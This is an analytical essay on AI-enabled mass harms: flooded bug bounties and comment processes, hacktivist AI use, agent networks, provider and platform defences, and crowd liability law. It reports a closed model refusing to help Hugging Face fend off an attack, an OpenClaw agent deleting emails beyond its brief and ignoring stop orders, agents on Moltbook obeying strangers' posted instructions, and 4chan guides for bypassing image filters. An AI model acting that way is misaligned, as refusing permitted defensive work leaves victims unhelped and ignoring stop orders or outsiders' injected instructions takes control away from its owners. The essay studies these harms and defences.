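In January 2024, two years before the Grok episode, sexualised AI images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. The research company Graphika traced them to 4chan, where users were competing to get such pictures past the filters of commercial image generators. Getting around the filters took more effort than using Grok did, and this kept the number of makers fairly small. Neves (2026), in *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms*, describes 4chan users who still take requests for nonconsensual images and share guides to bypassing safeguards, whereas most Grok users didn't need a guide.

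Grok's users did an enormous amount of harm, but they don't fit the mass-participation model well. Each image harmed the person in it whether or not anyone else made one. A filter that judged each request alone could have caught most of the requests, because people asked openly for what they wanted, and X eventually added such a filter. The episode is better evidence about recruitment, because very large numbers of requests came in within days once the tool was free, familiar and apparently without risk. However, the estimates count images, not the people who asked for them.

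### Bug reports that wore out a security team

The program curl transfers data over the internet, and Apple, Microsoft and many others include it in their operating systems. In April 2019 the project began paying people who reported security flaws in it. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that this worked well for years. The project paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. More than 15% of reports used to be real, but in 2025 that share fell below 5%, and the project ended the payments on 31 January 2026.

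The programme had always received bad reports, and about 65% of those submitted in its first five and a half years did not describe a bug at all. These were usually so obviously bad that the team could reject them within minutes. A long, well-written report takes far more time to disprove, and AI models made it easy for someone with no understanding of the code to produce one. Before the problem was at its worst, Stenberg warned that enough plausible but worthless reports could "cause a denial of service in the project".

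That comparison is quite exact. In July 2025, Stenberg estimated that each report occupied three or four of the team's seven members for between half an hour and three hours each. Eight reports had arrived in the previous week, so the work came to somewhere between

8 × 3 × 0.5 = 12 hours and 8 × 4 × 3 = 96 hours

Some members may have only about three hours a week for curl. The senders, meanwhile, may have spent a few minutes each.

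Stenberg classed only about 20% of the reports in the first half of 2025 as obvious AI output, but suspected that AI had misled other senders too. Many seemed to sincerely believe they were helping, and others presumably wanted the reward. The reward can't be the whole explanation, since other open-source projects that paid for reports, including Ruby, Node and Rails, had no meaningful increase over the same year. Stenberg does not know why curl was affected more.

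Stenberg writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the junk reports had disappeared by April. Reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate, nearly all of them involved AI, and 15–16% described real vulnerabilities. Ending the payments may have driven away the opportunists, or the models may have improved, and the timing is consistent with both explanations. More than twenty other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend.

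The curl maintainers' workload did not fall when the reports improved. In May, Stenberg described receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and a workload that worried his wife (Willison, 2026). The project accepted no vulnerability reports in July. Stenberg recalls in the collection of posts headed by *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) that the maintainers felt relief within days and went back to improving the program. In October they brought a release forward to fix 22 flaws, one of them serious. These reports make curl's users safer, as long as the maintainers don't give up on handling them.

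This case meets all three tests, although it was not an attack. A small team can deal with a few reports, but when reports take more hours than the team has, other work stops. Unlike traffic to a website, a report stays in the queue until somebody reads it, so the senders don't need to act at the same time or know of one another. Safeguards aimed at individuals achieved little. HackerOne, the service that handled the reports, lowered the reputation of people who sent bad ones, but they could open a new account the next week, and Stenberg felt that for each person who left "there are a thousand more". An AI provider would have had little reason to refuse them, since checking open-source code for flaws is useful work. Changing the terms for everyone did help, first by removing the reward and later by closing the queue.

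An organiser could try the same thing deliberately, for instance to keep a security team busy while attacking something else. Nothing in Stenberg's account suggests that anyone did so to curl.

### Comments to public bodies

Governments also need people to read what the public sends them. US federal agencies generally have to invite comments on a proposed rule and respond to the significant ones. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale et al., 2026) collected 42.3 million such comments from the past decade. About 25 million of them went to a single 2017 proceeding, in which the Federal Communications Commission was reconsidering its rules for internet providers. Many came from campaigns that gave supporters a template to submit, so organisers could flood a public body with comments well before language models could write them.

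Templates are easy to recognise. Spangher and colleagues used software to group near-identical comments, so a campaign with a million copies counted roughly as one text. A language model can word each supporter's letter differently, which makes this grouping much less effective and makes it look more as though each supporter had thought about the question.

A dispute in southern California shows how hard it can be to tell whether a campaign used AI. In June 2025 the region's air quality board voted 7–5 against rules to phase down gas heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 comments opposing them. Most agenda items attract fewer than ten. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, traces the comments to a campaign that a public affairs consultant ran through CiviClick, an advocacy company that advertises its use of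 AI. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that CiviClick's chief executive has since denied using AI in this campaign.

Agency staff wrote to 172 of the supposed senders. Only five replied; two confirmed their letters and three knew nothing about them. If those five were typical, anywhere from about 15% to 95% of the letters could have been sent without the person's knowledge. Several messages under different names came from one CiviClick address. One letter thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his staff had written.

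The consultant said the platform "made the ultimate difference", but he had an interest in saying so. The board was also under pressure from elsewhere. Almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue, and many of the 250 or so people who joined the meeting spoke about costs. Still, the margin was only two votes, so the letters could plausibly have affected the outcome.

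The use of AI is clearer in other campaigns. The MJ, a magazine for British local government, reports a confirmed AI-driven campaign that produced at least 1,588 objections to one planning application in Manchester. Longwall's *How AI is slowing down the planning system* describes a case in the Midlands where one resident sent more than 500 emails about a single application, all apparently written by AI. They included a 160-page response, full of errors and invented material, to a 35-page transport statement. The council presumably knew these emails came from one person, but it still had to deal with them.

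Much of the increase comes from people who are not part of a campaign. The MJ also reports that residents are using AI for parking appeals, complaints and requests for information, and that councils are receiving more of all three. The Planning Advisory Service's *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations* mentions growing numbers of AI-written responses to planning applications in England. Each of these people is entitled to write to the council and may have a good case. One objector accidentally submitted a whole conversation with ChatGPT, in which the chatbot suggested grounds for objection that the person had not raised.

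Not every public comment process has been flooded with AI-generated text. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* reports that a detection tool classed 131 of 144 comments from two recent federal proceedings as fully human and only two as fully AI-generated. However, the comments came mainly from companies and trade groups, and the institute expects AI floods to appear first in disputes that draw mass campaigns. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that energy projects and environmental rules have attracted such campaigns, and that some agencies are considering screening out AI-generated comments.

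Like the reports to curl, the uncoordinated letters use up staff time when enough people write. Organisers of deliberate campaigns, by contrast, want officials to believe that many people are writing. They need many apparent senders, but it may not matter how many are real, which supports the expectation that AI makes participants unnecessary. A model's developer can't solve this by refusing harmful requests, because a letter objecting to a gas heater rule is ordinary political speech. Officials would do better to check that the named senders exist and agree with their letters, and the California agency is considering a secure portal for comments.

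### How far hacktivists have adopted AI

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, researchers at the security company CloudSEK warned that AI had made it much easier to attack industrial control systems. According to a summary of an article in Security Boulevard, they reasoned that a chatbot can explain industrial equipment and its factory-set passwords to anyone, and that more than 40,000 such systems in the United States are reachable from the internet. Within hours of the attack on Iran, over 60 pro-Iranian groups had mobilised on Telegram.

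This describes what those groups could do, and the summary gives no count of attacks in which they used AI. Their best-documented activity in the first days was conventional flooding, most of it claimed by two groups. On 4 March the Cyber Jihad Movement, a hacktivist group that has pledged allegiance to al-Qaeda, called on "believing men and women" everywhere to join its campaign against the United States and other countries. Alexe suggests that AI could help such a group choose targets and tailor its appeals, but does not say that the group has used it this way.

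Evidence from the other large conflict points to slow adoption. *Forbidden Hyena hacktivists use AI-generated scripts against Russian companies* (2026), by the Russian security company BI.ZONE, reports that under 1% of attacks on Russian companies in 2025 involved AI. BI.ZONE found scripts on one hacktivist group's server that an AI model had evidently written, since they contained the detailed comments and readable names that attackers usually avoid. The scripts did routine jobs, such as keeping access to a computer after a break-in, and BI.ZONE called the tools "quite standard and primitive". The group's final aim was to encrypt its victims' systems and demand a ransom, so it was less like a protest crowd than the label "hacktivist" suggests.

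The 1% is probably too low. Investigators can recognise AI-written code when the attacker doesn't clean it up, but they can't tell whether someone asked a chatbot for advice or deleted the comments before using a script. The figure also covers all attacks on the companies BI.ZONE knows about, so it is weak evidence about volunteers in particular. It also predates the agents that broke into a hundred companies' websites in the autumn of 2026.

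Neves cites a CrowdStrike finding that attacks by adversaries who use AI rose by 89% in 2025. This can be consistent with BI.ZONE's figure. If AI featured in 0.5% of attacks one year and the number of those attacks rose by 89% while the total stayed the same, the share would be only about 0.95%. Neves also concludes that extremists remain well behind ordinary criminals in their use of AI, and have mostly used it for translation and propaganda.

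Hacktivists may be slow to adopt AI because their flooding attacks already work without it. CloudSEK's warning concerns attacks on equipment, where lack of technical knowledge is an obstacle and a few people can cause physical damage, as prosecutors say CARR's members did. A group that used AI for these attacks would become more dangerous without becoming larger, so it would fail the numbers test.

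### Agents that their owners barely watch

In early 2026, many people began running their own AI agents, which volunteers could lend to a campaign. OpenClaw is an always-on AI assistant that anyone can set up. Its users could register their agents on Moltbook, a social network where agents post and people are only supposed to watch. Saito, Godsoe and Tan (2026) note in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* that over 770,000 agents registered within weeks.

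The number of registered accounts is far higher than the number of people involved. Fortune (2026) reports that registrations had passed 1.6 million by early February, but researchers at the security company Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners in the site's database. One of the researchers, Gal Nagli, said he had told his agent to register a million accounts. If the total included those accounts, the remaining 600,000 would average about 35 per owner, well below the Carnegie Endowment's average of nearly ninety. Many of the remaining accounts may never have done anything.

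Some of the agents clearly acted without close supervision. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* reports that more than 1,000 of them, in over 70 countries, followed harmless instructions from strangers' posts within a week. Saito and colleagues describe a case in which the owner was watching but still had trouble intervening. The owner had asked an OpenClaw agent only to suggest which emails to delete, but it began deleting them and ignored repeated orders to stop until the owner shut it down by hand.

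Thousands of people are willing to leave an agent running with access to their accounts, which removes one obstacle to a volunteer campaign. But if agents take instructions from strangers, an organiser may not need the owners' agreement. Such a campaign would resemble an ordinary botnet, or the Megaupload attacks, in which disguised links drew in bystanders. The agents' owners would be victims as much as participants. Defenders would have to make agents harder to mislead, since warning or prosecuting owners who didn't know their agents were involved would do little good.

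Moltbook is weak evidence that agents would make an effective crowd. Zenity Labs found hundreds of active agents, while the site's figures implied tens of thousands. It regards its count as a minimum. People could easily direct what the agents posted, and much of the activity was repetitive or spam. The researchers found no sign of large-scale collaboration among the agents, so an organiser would probably still have to supply the plan.

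### Has anyone organised a crowd of agents?

A limited search of news coverage up to early December 2026 found no campaign in which many volunteers lent AI agents to a shared attack, though it could easily have missed a call on a small Telegram channel or in a language other than English. It did find the opposite arrangement, such as the lone operator in the Acronis case. Saito and colleagues discuss a hacktivist who sets up a team of agents and lets it choose its own methods, but this is a hypothetical scenario they constructed to test the laws of war. The AI use they document in the war in Ukraine is by a Russian military intelligence unit.

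Investigators might not recognise such a campaign if it happened. A thousand volunteers' agents, each working on a different target in a different way, could look like a thousand unrelated attackers, particularly to a security company that sees only attacks on its own customers. The organiser's public appeal for volunteers would be the easiest part to notice, as it was for the IT Army and NoName057(16).

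The absence of such cases so far is only modest evidence that organisers don't want a crowd of agents. By December 2026, cheap agents that regularly break into real websites had been documented for only about three months, and the IT Army took longer than that to give its volunteers a simple installer for much simpler tools. An early sign would be an organiser asking supporters for access to their AI accounts, as the IT Army asked for cloud accounts. Neves has observed "sovereign citizens", who reject the government's authority over them, swapping prompts and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions, but this sharing is on a far smaller scale and has a different purpose.

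## What platforms and AI providers can do

An organiser who wanted to borrow supporters' AI accounts would have to ask for them somewhere, most likely on Telegram. Supporters would need an agent framework, which they could download from a code-sharing site, and a model, which most would use through an AI company. The messaging platform, the code-sharing site and the AI company can each refuse service, and the target can defend itself whether or not they do.

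### The recruitment channel

Telegram tolerated most criminal channels until its chief executive, Pavel Durov, was arrested in 2024. It blocked more than 43.5 million channels and groups in 2025, according to *Telegram’s Crackdown in 2026 and Why Cyber Criminals Are Still Winning* (2026), by the security company Check Point. By early 2026 Telegram was removing 80,000 to 140,000 a day, up from 10,000 to 30,000. Check Point links about a fifth of the blocked channels to crime that directly affects businesses.

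Hacktivists lost channels too, but they soon opened new ones. Telegram removed NoName057(16)'s main channel, which had over 30,000 subscribers. The group had a replacement within days, according to SOCRadar's *Top Dark Web Telegram Groups & Channels 2026* (2026). Dark Storm Team, which claims responsibility for political attacks and also sells DDoS attacks, recovered quickly too. StealthMole's *Dark Storm Team* (2026) describes a notice to members on 1 May 2025 that Telegram had banned the group's owner, who calls himself GLITCH. The next day he returned under another account and told members the group now knew how to avoid another ban.

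Organisers recover from bans quickly because they prepare. Check Point found that many create spare channels in advance, often with subscribers already in them. Some also make people request to join, which keeps out automated moderators. After a ban, bots and allied groups pass the new address to followers.

Many followers still don't return. *DarkGram* (2024), a study of criminal channels on Telegram, looked at 64 that disappeared and found that a median of 43.8% of followers moved to the replacement within a week. By June 2026 NoName057(16)'s new channel had about 2,200 subscribers, or

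2,200 ÷ 30,000 ≈ 7%

of the old audience. Channels that offered hacking materials kept 65.3% of their followers, presumably because those people wanted something they couldn't easily get elsewhere.

The 93% who did not come back may have included few attackers, since the group has only an estimated 4,000 supporters. Those supporters can keep attacking without the public channel, so removing it probably disrupts recruitment and publicity more than attacks already under way. Removal would therefore be most useful in the first days of a campaign, when people are joining fastest.

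Security companies disagree about whether bans will eventually drive criminals off Telegram. Kaspersky (2025) monitored over 800 blocked channels and concludes that sharply higher blocking rates are making fraudsters explore alternatives. But Check Point describes a group called AKULA that moved to another app in early 2025 and came back because too few followers went with it. Some evidence from Discord, a rival chat service, suggests that persistent bans work. *Assessing the Aftermath* found that Discord often banned booters' channels quickly, and that these channels attracted far fewer subscribers than the ones on Telegram. However, booters may have neglected Discord because Telegram was available.

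Platforms also ban people who have done nothing wrong. Tunik-Fryz (2025) reports that Telegram temporarily blocked five Ukrainian open-source intelligence channels during the war without explanation. Charter 97 (2026) describes a Belarusian community chat with 7,418 subscribers that Telegram blocked after someone posted illegal material in it. The administrators say they deleted the post within half an hour, but someone had already taken a screenshot and complained. They also say that many accounts with Russian phone numbers joined at once. A crowd could silence its opponents the same way, by posting illegal material in their chats and then reporting it.

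A platform that removes a group's channel may also face retaliation. Paganini (2023), in *Anonymous Sudan launched a DDoS attack against Telegram*, reports that the group flooded Telegram with traffic after losing a channel with about 120,000 users.

Closing a channel also deprives defenders of information. DFRLab's *Another battlefield* identified four peaks in posting on Russian hacktivist channels, each followed by a notable hacking incident. Police can benefit from an open channel too, since Telegram may now disclose users' IP addresses and phone numbers to the authorities. Arete's *Telegram changes privacy policy* notes that Telegram previously promised to do this only for terrorism suspects.

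### The agent framework and the site that hosts it

In September 2026 the Chinese security company ThreatBook acquired CyberStrikeAI, a free framework that tests networks by attacking them. Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* describes how the framework combines more than 100 security tools with software that directs them. CyberStrikeAI's page on the code-sharing site GitHub carried a notice to use it only on systems people owned or had permission to test.

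Criminals used CyberStrikeAI in an October campaign that checked at least 19 organisations, most of them in Japan, for weaknesses, according to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026). In late November, Swiss and Italian cybersecurity agencies warned about attacks with CyberStrikeAI and similar frameworks. On 26 November, ThreatBook announced that it was discontinuing the tool's open-source version, and removed it from GitHub.

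By the time ThreatBook withdrew the open-source version of CyberStrikeAI, it had over 1,300 forks, which are copies that others can change and republish. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) found that independent forks were still available after the withdrawal. ThreatBook could only warn people that they might be unsafe. Anyone who already had a working copy lost little more than future updates, and could switch to ARTEX, Cairn or another framework. The Swiss agency said that the number of AI agents accessible over the internet had almost doubled since October.

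The withdrawal may still deter a lone beginner, who now has to choose among unfamiliar copies and risks infecting their own computer. It deters a crowd much less, because the organiser can find a safe copy and send it to everyone. Framework developers could instead require users to prove that they control a target before attacking it. That might work in software that runs on the developer's servers, but anyone can delete the check from open-source code.

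Honest testers lost a free tool. ThreatBook's *News Releases* lists a replacement, CyberStrikeAI Pro, as part of a product the company launched in October, so the company may also have had a commercial reason to end the free version. A company that controls access can at least find out who its customers are, but students and small organisations may find the new version harder to get or afford.

### Judging one account or linking many

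AI companies are better placed to notice misuse than GitHub or the developer of a downloaded framework, because every request to a closed model passes through their systems. But a single conversation may reveal very little. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese studio that used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on its dating apps. Over two weeks, these personas talked to at least 25,000 real users, who believed they were human. The instructions to Claude resembled those for an ordinary role-playing app, and the deception became clear only when investigators looked at the whole operation.

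Companies look for accounts that work together. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that the company banned a cluster of accounts linked to a Russian content farm and a network that ran a fake dating agency. Google also disables malicious accounts on Gemini. Anthropic says that when it finds accounts belonging to resale networks, it tries to identify the organisation behind them instead of banning each account separately.

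Even then, a ban may not last. Anthropic attributes one campaign to the Chinese company Alibaba, which it accuses of collecting Claude's answers to train its own models. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. At its peak the campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts:

3,000,000 ÷ 3,500 ≈ 860 requests per account per day

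That is far more than a person would type, though a busy coding agent might send as many.

These networks were single organisations pretending to be many customers, and they left signs of it, such as disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. Volunteers in a campaign would be real customers, each with their own phone, bank card and home connection, and perhaps years of innocent use. Anthropic has also updated its automated checks to detect the highest-risk actors, but few volunteers would resemble them.

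Volunteers all follow the organiser's plan, so a provider can look for patterns across their requests. Suppose that five people a day normally ask a model to examine a particular city's website, and one day 1,000 do. None of them looks suspicious alone, but the total is 200 times the usual number. If the organiser gave each volunteer a different city, the provider would have to look for similar instructions instead.

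A crowd also creates many more records than one careful person. If investigators notice only one participant in 200, they will still find about five in a crowd of 1,000. Any of the five may have pasted the organiser's message into a chatbot, and investigators can then search other accounts for it. People do put revealing documents into chatbots. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes members of a covert influence operation who asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that described how the operation tried to avoid detection.

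Similarities between accounts don't always prove a connection. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes an influence operation that posted images already shared by another, which investigators did not consider enough to establish a link. A provider also sees only its own part of a campaign. The dating studio used several companies' models for different tasks, so Anthropic had to share its findings with other developers.

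Platforms and AI providers also have little time to respond. IT Pro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports a case in which attackers used agents to take over a cloud system, then plan, build and carry out a mass theft of passwords in under six hours. A week-long investigation would help identify such attackers but would come too late to stop them.

Linking accounts reduces privacy, because the provider has to keep and compare conversations from many innocent people. It can also produce false matches. A thousand students who paste the same security exercise into a chatbot could look much like a volunteer campaign, so a person should review the evidence before the provider bans a group of linked accounts.

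### Identity checks and spending limits

Professional security testers and criminals often ask for the same help. OpenAI's response is Trusted Access for Cyber, which offers several levels of access to defenders who verify their identity, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *OpenAI TAC Program Expands Defender Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber* (2026). Anthropic can demand identification when it detects signs of abuse, and bans accounts that don't provide it.

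Strict access rules can shut out everyone if a company can't apply them precisely. Particle.news' *Five Eyes Warns Frontier AI Will Rapidly Raise Cyber Risk* reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from its two most capable models. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off worldwide.

Attackers can avoid identity checks by using someone else's account. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic investigated a French-speaking hacktivist who worked alone for a month using stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a customer's account. By switching between keys, the hacktivist mixed malicious requests with those of the keys' rightful owners. The hacktivist attacked 42 targets, including political parties and media outlets, and got inside at least 14. The hacktivist took about 140,000 records, including people's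 political opinions, from one campaign platform.

Demand for such access is growing. Google found that average prices for stolen AI accounts more than doubled in 2026, according to SecurityBrief. A volunteer campaign would not have to buy accounts, because its members could pass the identity check using their real identities and then lend their own. The provider would still have their names, which might deter some of them, since many of Operation Payback's recruits joined believing that nobody would find them.

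Spending limits affect lone operators more than crowds. If a provider limited new accounts to $100 a month, the operator behind the $5,000 Cairn campaign would have needed 50 accounts, while a thousand volunteers sharing the cost would each have stayed far below the limit. Harder attacks would be more difficult to divide. Breaking into the AI Security Institute's test network had a median cost of $168, so one new account's limit would not cover a complete attempt, although agents on several accounts could share the work.

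Such a limit gives an organiser a new reason to recruit people or steal more keys. It is still worth having because it protects customers whose accounts are stolen. The OpenCode users who lost as much as $1,700 would have lost $100 at most. The main drawback is that legitimate new customers, such as a start-up that suddenly needs to run many agents, have to wait for permission.

### The dispute over open-weight models

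These checks don't apply to someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer, where the developer can't monitor its use. Forlini reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that open models could lead to widespread and devastating cyberattacks and said governments may need to restrict them. Jessica Ji of Georgetown told Forlini that attackers can use similarly capable open models, which cost less but may be harder to set up. An organiser could set one up for the whole crowd.

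Anthropic also argues that Claude's safeguards don't carry over when another company trains a model on its answers, but dangerous abilities can. It accuses the Chinese developer Z.ai of using this method to improve its GLM models, which compete with Claude.

Safeguards against misuse can also block defenders, because analysing an intrusion often means showing a model the attacker's code and commands, and these can easily trigger a refusal. In July 2026 an autonomous agent attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Hugging Face first asked a closed model for help, but the model's safeguards led it to refuse. The company then turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, which helped it fend off the attack.

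The example shows that excessive refusals can leave a victim without help. It is weaker evidence that open models benefit defenders more than attackers overall, because a closed model with fewer restrictions might have worked just as well. Identity-verified programmes offer such models, but a victim that has not joined one may not have time to wait for approval. Providers could reduce the need for open models by approving hospitals, councils and small companies before they are attacked. Defenders who handle confidential data may still prefer a model that runs on their own machines.

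Both sides also have commercial interests, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Hugging Face depends on open ones. Restrictions would come too late for models that people have already downloaded, as with the forks of CyberStrikeAI. They could help with future models that are much better at hacking than those already available, but only if developers in other countries held theirs back too.

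### Defending the target

A website can filter out a flood of malicious requests without knowing who sent them. Its traffic goes first to a protection company with a large network, which discards requests that look like part of an attack and passes on the rest. Leonid Yuldashev, a cybersecurity expert who spoke to Vot Tak, called wider use of such filtering the most effective long-term defence, according to The Moscow Times.

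In the earlier example, 2,000 active computers could overload a website. If a filter removes 95% of their traffic, the organisers need

2,000 ÷ 0.05 = 40,000 active computers

If a tenth of recruits are active at any time, having 40,000 active at once takes 400,000 recruits, more than the IT Army's channel had at its peak. However, the filter needs enough capacity for the whole flood, and floods are getting larger. *Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that attacks on European organisations fell by 42% in the first half of 2026 but reached record intensity.

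Filtering costs money and lets another company handle the site's traffic. It also blocks some real visitors, particularly when attackers use ordinary home connections. If a site has 50,000 visitors a day and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of them, 500 people a day can't get through.

Break-ins require different defences, many of them familiar. TrendAI's researchers said of the attacks on Japan that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors". One intruder entered a server that still had its factory-set password. Changing such passwords and installing updates promptly protects an organisation against both lone operators and crowds. Antivirus software that recognises known malicious programs is becoming less dependable. Anthropic found a Russian espionage group whose agents automatically rebuilt their tools whenever security products detected them. Good basic security can't stop every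 attack either, and the French-speaking hacktivist got into at least four websites through a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program for running websites.

Yuldashev estimates that about 80% of websites have some protection against floods, and calls the remaining 20% highly vulnerable. Attackers can find these sites automatically, so protecting one site may send a crowd to another. This matters especially when organisers want publicity and would accept any ministry or town council as a target. Government sites made up nearly a third of the NoName057(16) targets that researchers identified.

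Organisations can also prepare to work without their websites. Before Denmark's local elections in November 2025, authorities printed paper voter lists and bought generators and camping lanterns for polling stations. NoName057(16) temporarily took several Danish government and party websites offline, but voting went ahead without disruption.

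## How the law could respond

Suppose an organiser posts one instruction on Telegram, to break into the systems of companies that supply a certain country's army and copy anything useful. The instruction doesn't name a company. A thousand supporters each paste it into their own AI agent and leave the agent running overnight. The agents choose different targets; 950 fail and 50 break in. If each break-in costs the victim $50,000, the total damage is $2.5 million.

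No court appears to have decided a case like this, so lawyers would have to argue from rules that legislators wrote with human attackers in mind.

### What the participants intended

An AI agent isn't a legal person, so a court can't convict it and would most likely treat it as its user's tool. Prosecutors would then have to prove the user's intent, even though the user may never have heard of the company the agent broke into.

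Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to make a computer do something with the intention of gaining access that one knows to be unauthorised, even if one has no particular computer in mind. Despite its age, this rule fits the agents well. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has no equivalent clause, but prosecutors could argue that someone who starts an agent intends to access whichever computers it can get into, just as a burglar who tries every door in a street intends to enter whichever house is unlocked.

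The wording of the goal probably matters more than who chose the target. "Get into the systems" describes an unlawful aim. If the organiser had written "find out everything you can about the army's suppliers", a participant might honestly have expected the agent to read only public websites. Prosecutors would then have to show that the participant knew it would break into systems, for instance by proving that they had installed a framework built for attacks. American courts also treat people who deliberately avoid learning an obvious fact as if they knew it.

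An agent may do more damage than its user wanted, for example by disabling a supplier's ordering system when it was only meant to copy files. In the United States, someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation commits a further offence by recklessly damaging it, so the user can be guilty of that offence without having wanted the damage. Leaving an agent to attack strangers overnight looks fairly reckless, and will look more so as people learn how often agents exceed their instructions.

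### The 950 whose agents failed

The British access offence doesn't require success, so a participant whose agent failed could be guilty of the same crime as one whose agent got in. In the United States the charge would be attempt, which requires intent and a substantial step towards the crime. Starting the agent is probably a substantial step, because the person has nothing left to do. Failed attempts would be harder to prove than the 50 successful ones, since a company that kept an agent out may not have noticed it.

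Conspiracy law could make these participants guilty of other people's break-ins too. In *Pinkerton v. United States* (1946), the Supreme Court upheld a man's conviction for tax offences that his brother committed as part of their shared plan. Under that rule, a member of a conspiracy can be guilty of any foreseeable crime that another member commits to further it. If the 1,000 participants formed one conspiracy, each could in theory be guilty of all 50 break-ins.

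It isn't clear that the participants formed a single conspiracy. Each of the 1,000 participants accepted the organiser's plan but may have had no contact with the others. In *Kotteakos v. United States* (1946), the Supreme Court held that borrowers who had each obtained fraudulent loans through the same broker had not all joined a single conspiracy. A year later, in *Blumenthal v. United States*, it found a single conspiracy among whisky salesmen who had not dealt with one another but must have known that others were part of the same illegal scheme.

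Participants who watched a public counter climb to 1,000 resemble the salesmen, while someone who found the instruction on a forum and tried it alone is more like one of the borrowers. A common plan is also harder to prove for break-ins than for floods, because an agent can break in alone but participants in a flood depend on one another. This difference matters less if the agents share what they find.

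English law is less severe on this point. Since *R v Jogee* in the Supreme Court in 2016, a person is an accomplice only if they intended to assist or encourage the crime, and foreseeing the crime isn't enough by itself. A participant whose agent failed, and who did nothing to help the others, would probably be guilty only of their own offence and perhaps conspiracy.

### The organiser and the toolmaker

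The organiser, who wrote a sentence and ran no agent, could still be convicted in the United States, where someone who intentionally induces or helps another person to commit a federal crime is as guilty as the person who commits it. Such a charge requires a completed crime, and the 50 break-ins meet that requirement. If all 1,000 agents had failed, prosecutors would have had to rely on attempt or conspiracy, because the general federal offence of soliciting a crime covers only violent crimes.

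In England it is an offence to encourage or assist a crime even if nobody goes on to commit it. The Computer Misuse Act also punishes people who supply an "article" for use in hacking, and an article can be any program or data in electronic form. Parliament was thinking of hacking tools and stolen passwords, but a ready-to-paste instruction for an AI agent could also count.

An organiser might respond by being vague. "These companies should pay for what they've done" is political speech, and American law protects even the advocacy of crime unless the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. The protection is much weaker for working instructions that someone supplies to help others commit a particular crime. But as agents need less detail, the gap between a slogan and a working instruction gets smaller, because a capable agent might treat the slogan as a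 goal.

The person who built the agent framework is further from the crime. Most developers of security tools know that some users will break the law, but this does not mean they want to help them. The British offence also covers a supplier who believes that an article is likely to be used for hacking, which could include an honest developer whose free tool has become popular with criminals. A notice telling users to test only their own systems helps such a developer, but it would help less if the developer also answered questions in the campaign's chat room.

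### Dividing the damage

Crowds also make it harder for courts to compensate victims, because a court usually has only a few of the offenders before it. The U.S. Supreme Court (2014) faced this problem with Doyle Paroline, who had admitted possessing between 150 and 300 images of child sexual abuse. Two of them showed a girl who was a young woman by the time of the case and used the name Amy in court. Thousands of people had traded her images. She asked Paroline for her entire loss, nearly $3.4 million, most of it lost earnings.

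The trial judge awarded Amy nothing because the government could not show which of her losses would have been avoided if Paroline had never had the images. But the appeal court held that every possessor owed the whole amount, according to the Federalist Society's account of the case.

In *Paroline v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected both answers by five votes to four. It accepted that victims of many wrongdoers should not go without redress, but warned that taking this logic too far would make each possessor the cause of all the harm. A judge should instead order an amount that reflects the defendant's "relative role" in causing the loss. That amount would not be severe for someone like Paroline, but it should not be "a token or nominal amount" either, according to the majority opinion as quoted by Courthouse News. Judges can consider how many other offenders there are, how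 many of them the authorities are likely to convict, how many images the defendant had, and whether the defendant passed them on.

*Paroline* interprets a statute on child abuse images, so it doesn't bind a judge in a hacking case. For most other federal crimes, American judges who order restitution can make each defendant liable for the full loss or divide it according to each one's contribution and means. The ruling would be a natural guide for a judge who wanted to divide the loss.

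Suppose that the police catch participants at the rate at which prosecutors charged PayPal's attackers, 14 in every 3,000. They would then catch about five of the 1,000. The result depends almost entirely on how the judge divides the loss:

| Rule | If your agent got in, you owe | If your agent failed, you owe | Victims can expect from five people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person pays for their own agent's damage | $50,000 | Nothing | $12,500 on average |
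| Equal shares among all 1,000 | $2,500 | $2,500 | $12,500 |
| Equal shares among the five the police catch | $500,000 | $500,000 | $2.5 million, if they can pay |
| Everyone is liable for everything | Up to $2.5 million | Up to $2.5 million | $2.5 million, if they can pay |

Under *Paroline*, judges should consider both the total number of offenders and the number likely to be convicted. In the example, using the first number gives $2,500 each, while using the second gives $500,000, or 200 times as much. Chief Justice Roberts objected in his dissent that a court could do no more than "pick an arbitrary number" (quoted in Wisconsin State Public Defender, 2014). The example supports his objection, although judges do have a principle for giving an organiser a larger share than a participant.

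Justice Sotomayor, who also dissented, would have made Paroline liable for the full amount and let him pay in instalments. According to the Federalist Society, she reasoned that possessors act as part of a network and know they are adding to a larger harm. Her reasoning fits people who knowingly join a campaign fairly well. But full liability could leave one participant who owns a house paying for 50 break-ins because the other four have no money.

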